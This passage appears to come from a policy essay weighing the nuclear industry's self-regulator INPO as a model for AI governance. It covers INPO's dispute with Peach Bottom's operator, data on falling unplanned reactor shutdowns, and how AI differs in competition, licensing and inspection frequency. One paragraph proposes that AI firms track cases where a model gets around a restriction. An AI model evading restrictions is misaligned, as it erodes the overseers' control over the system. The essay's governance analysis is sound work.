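The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can revoke a plant's licence, backs up INPO's oversight. INPO's dispute with Philadelphia Electric shows why that matters. INPO repeatedly found that managers at the company's Peach Bottom plant were not enforcing proper standards. When a stern letter and a private meeting with the chief executive did not solve the problem, INPO formed an industry panel, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to force its top managers into early retirement. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes what seems to be the same case and adds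 that INPO leaked damaging information to the NRC, so embarrassment had not been enough by itself.

### How much credit INPO deserves

David and colleagues measured how often reactors at 47 plants shut down unexpectedly, usually because equipment had failed or an operator had made a mistake. Most of these shutdowns were sudden, which strains the equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident. The last column below adjusts for differences such as how recently a plant had refuelled.

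| Period | Average run before any shutdown | Risk of an unplanned shutdown, relative to 1976–79 |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 26 days | 100% |
| 1980–85 | 33 days | 80% |
| 1986–91 | 53 days | 51% |

The risk roughly halved, but every operator had joined INPO, so there were no non-members to compare with. The NRC was also demanding better control rooms and more training, inspecting plants more often, and keeping some unsafe ones shut for years. David and colleagues say the NRC led the safety drive.

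The plants with the worst records improved most. INPO's grades may have shamed their owners into action, but regulators also watch the worst plants most closely, and some of those plants had probably been unlucky in the 1970s. Even Peach Bottom's improvement is less clear in these figures than in the usual account. The risk at its two reactors was about 14% and 25% lower in 1986–91 than before the accident, but neither change was statistically significant. However, the later period probably includes some years under the old managers.

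Taylor and Wolak mention other things that helped later, including mergers that put more plants under experienced operators and new pricing rules that rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied the sale of about half of America's commercial reactors to companies whose prices were not regulated. After the sales, safety improved at those reactors relative to the ones that had not changed hands. All the operators belonged to INPO, so membership cannot explain the difference.

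Detailed accounts describe INPO finding problems and forcing changes, so it probably made plants safer. But the evidence does not show how much of the improvement it caused, or that it would have succeeded without the NRC.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Researchers disagree about how much AI has in common with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, many of them about weapons. Critics object to the comparison because AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and develops unpredictably. Hatz replies that even a failed comparison can be useful, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

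*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. It acknowledges that nuclear weapons are subject to physical constraints and central control that AI lacks, so it limits the comparison to civilian power. This only partly answers the objection, because power stations are also large and in known places, while anyone can copy a downloadable AI model.

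Ellis seems to have doubted that even other conventional industries could copy INPO. His 2015 talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, was subtitled "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" Whether AI companies could copy INPO depends on five conditions.

Researchers could test the effects of voluntary codes in both industries because consistent annual records existed of pounds of chemicals released and of unplanned nuclear shutdowns. AI has no equivalent record, and the AI Incident Database relies mainly on what journalists find out. Nuclear operators tracked unplanned shutdowns, a common failure that could lead to something worse, rather than waiting to count meltdowns. AI companies could similarly track cases in which a model gets around a restriction, if they agreed on a definition and published the figures.

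Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a disaster at one AI developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. The Hugging Face break-in gives this some support, since companies that had nothing to do with it soon signed new promises. But Taylor and Wolak point out that the public could replace nuclear power with other sources of electricity, while banks seemed too important to close even after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments increasingly regard AI as essential too, so its developers may have less to fear from a scandal than nuclear operators did. The nuclear industry also acted late, creating INPO only after Three Mile Island, even though its companies had, as Trout notes, shared the cost of major accidents since 1975.

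The comparison with AI is weakest on competition. Regulators set the prices most nuclear utilities could charge, so a company lost little by helping another run its plant safely. AI developers have no such protection from their rivals. Hausman's results show that market pressure does not always harm safety. But a reactor earns money only while it is running, so its owner profits from preventing breakdowns, whereas an AI developer can make money from a model it has barely tested.

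The nuclear industry already had a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant if its owner ignored the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. AI developers in the United States do not need an operating licence, so a standards body could not rely on a similar threat. *Beyond Training* also finds self-regulation weak. It rates how well four systems of governance would support 20 technical measures for overseeing AI, and self-regulation without independent certification comes last. That is the only system rated as blocking any of the measures, because no independent party could verify the results. The paper accepts that a consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could do better.

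Trout says the Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. He wants a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that would also inspect them. He works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not pay for the research. His proposal would give a private body some power over its members, but it depends on legislation, so it is also an argument that voluntary membership is not enough.

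Nuclear plants run for decades, so INPO could inspect the same one many times and pass on what it learned. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in the two years between typical INPO inspections. Inspectors could still examine things that change more slowly, such as how a company decides whether to release a model and who can overrule the safety team, but they would have to test the models far more often than every two years.
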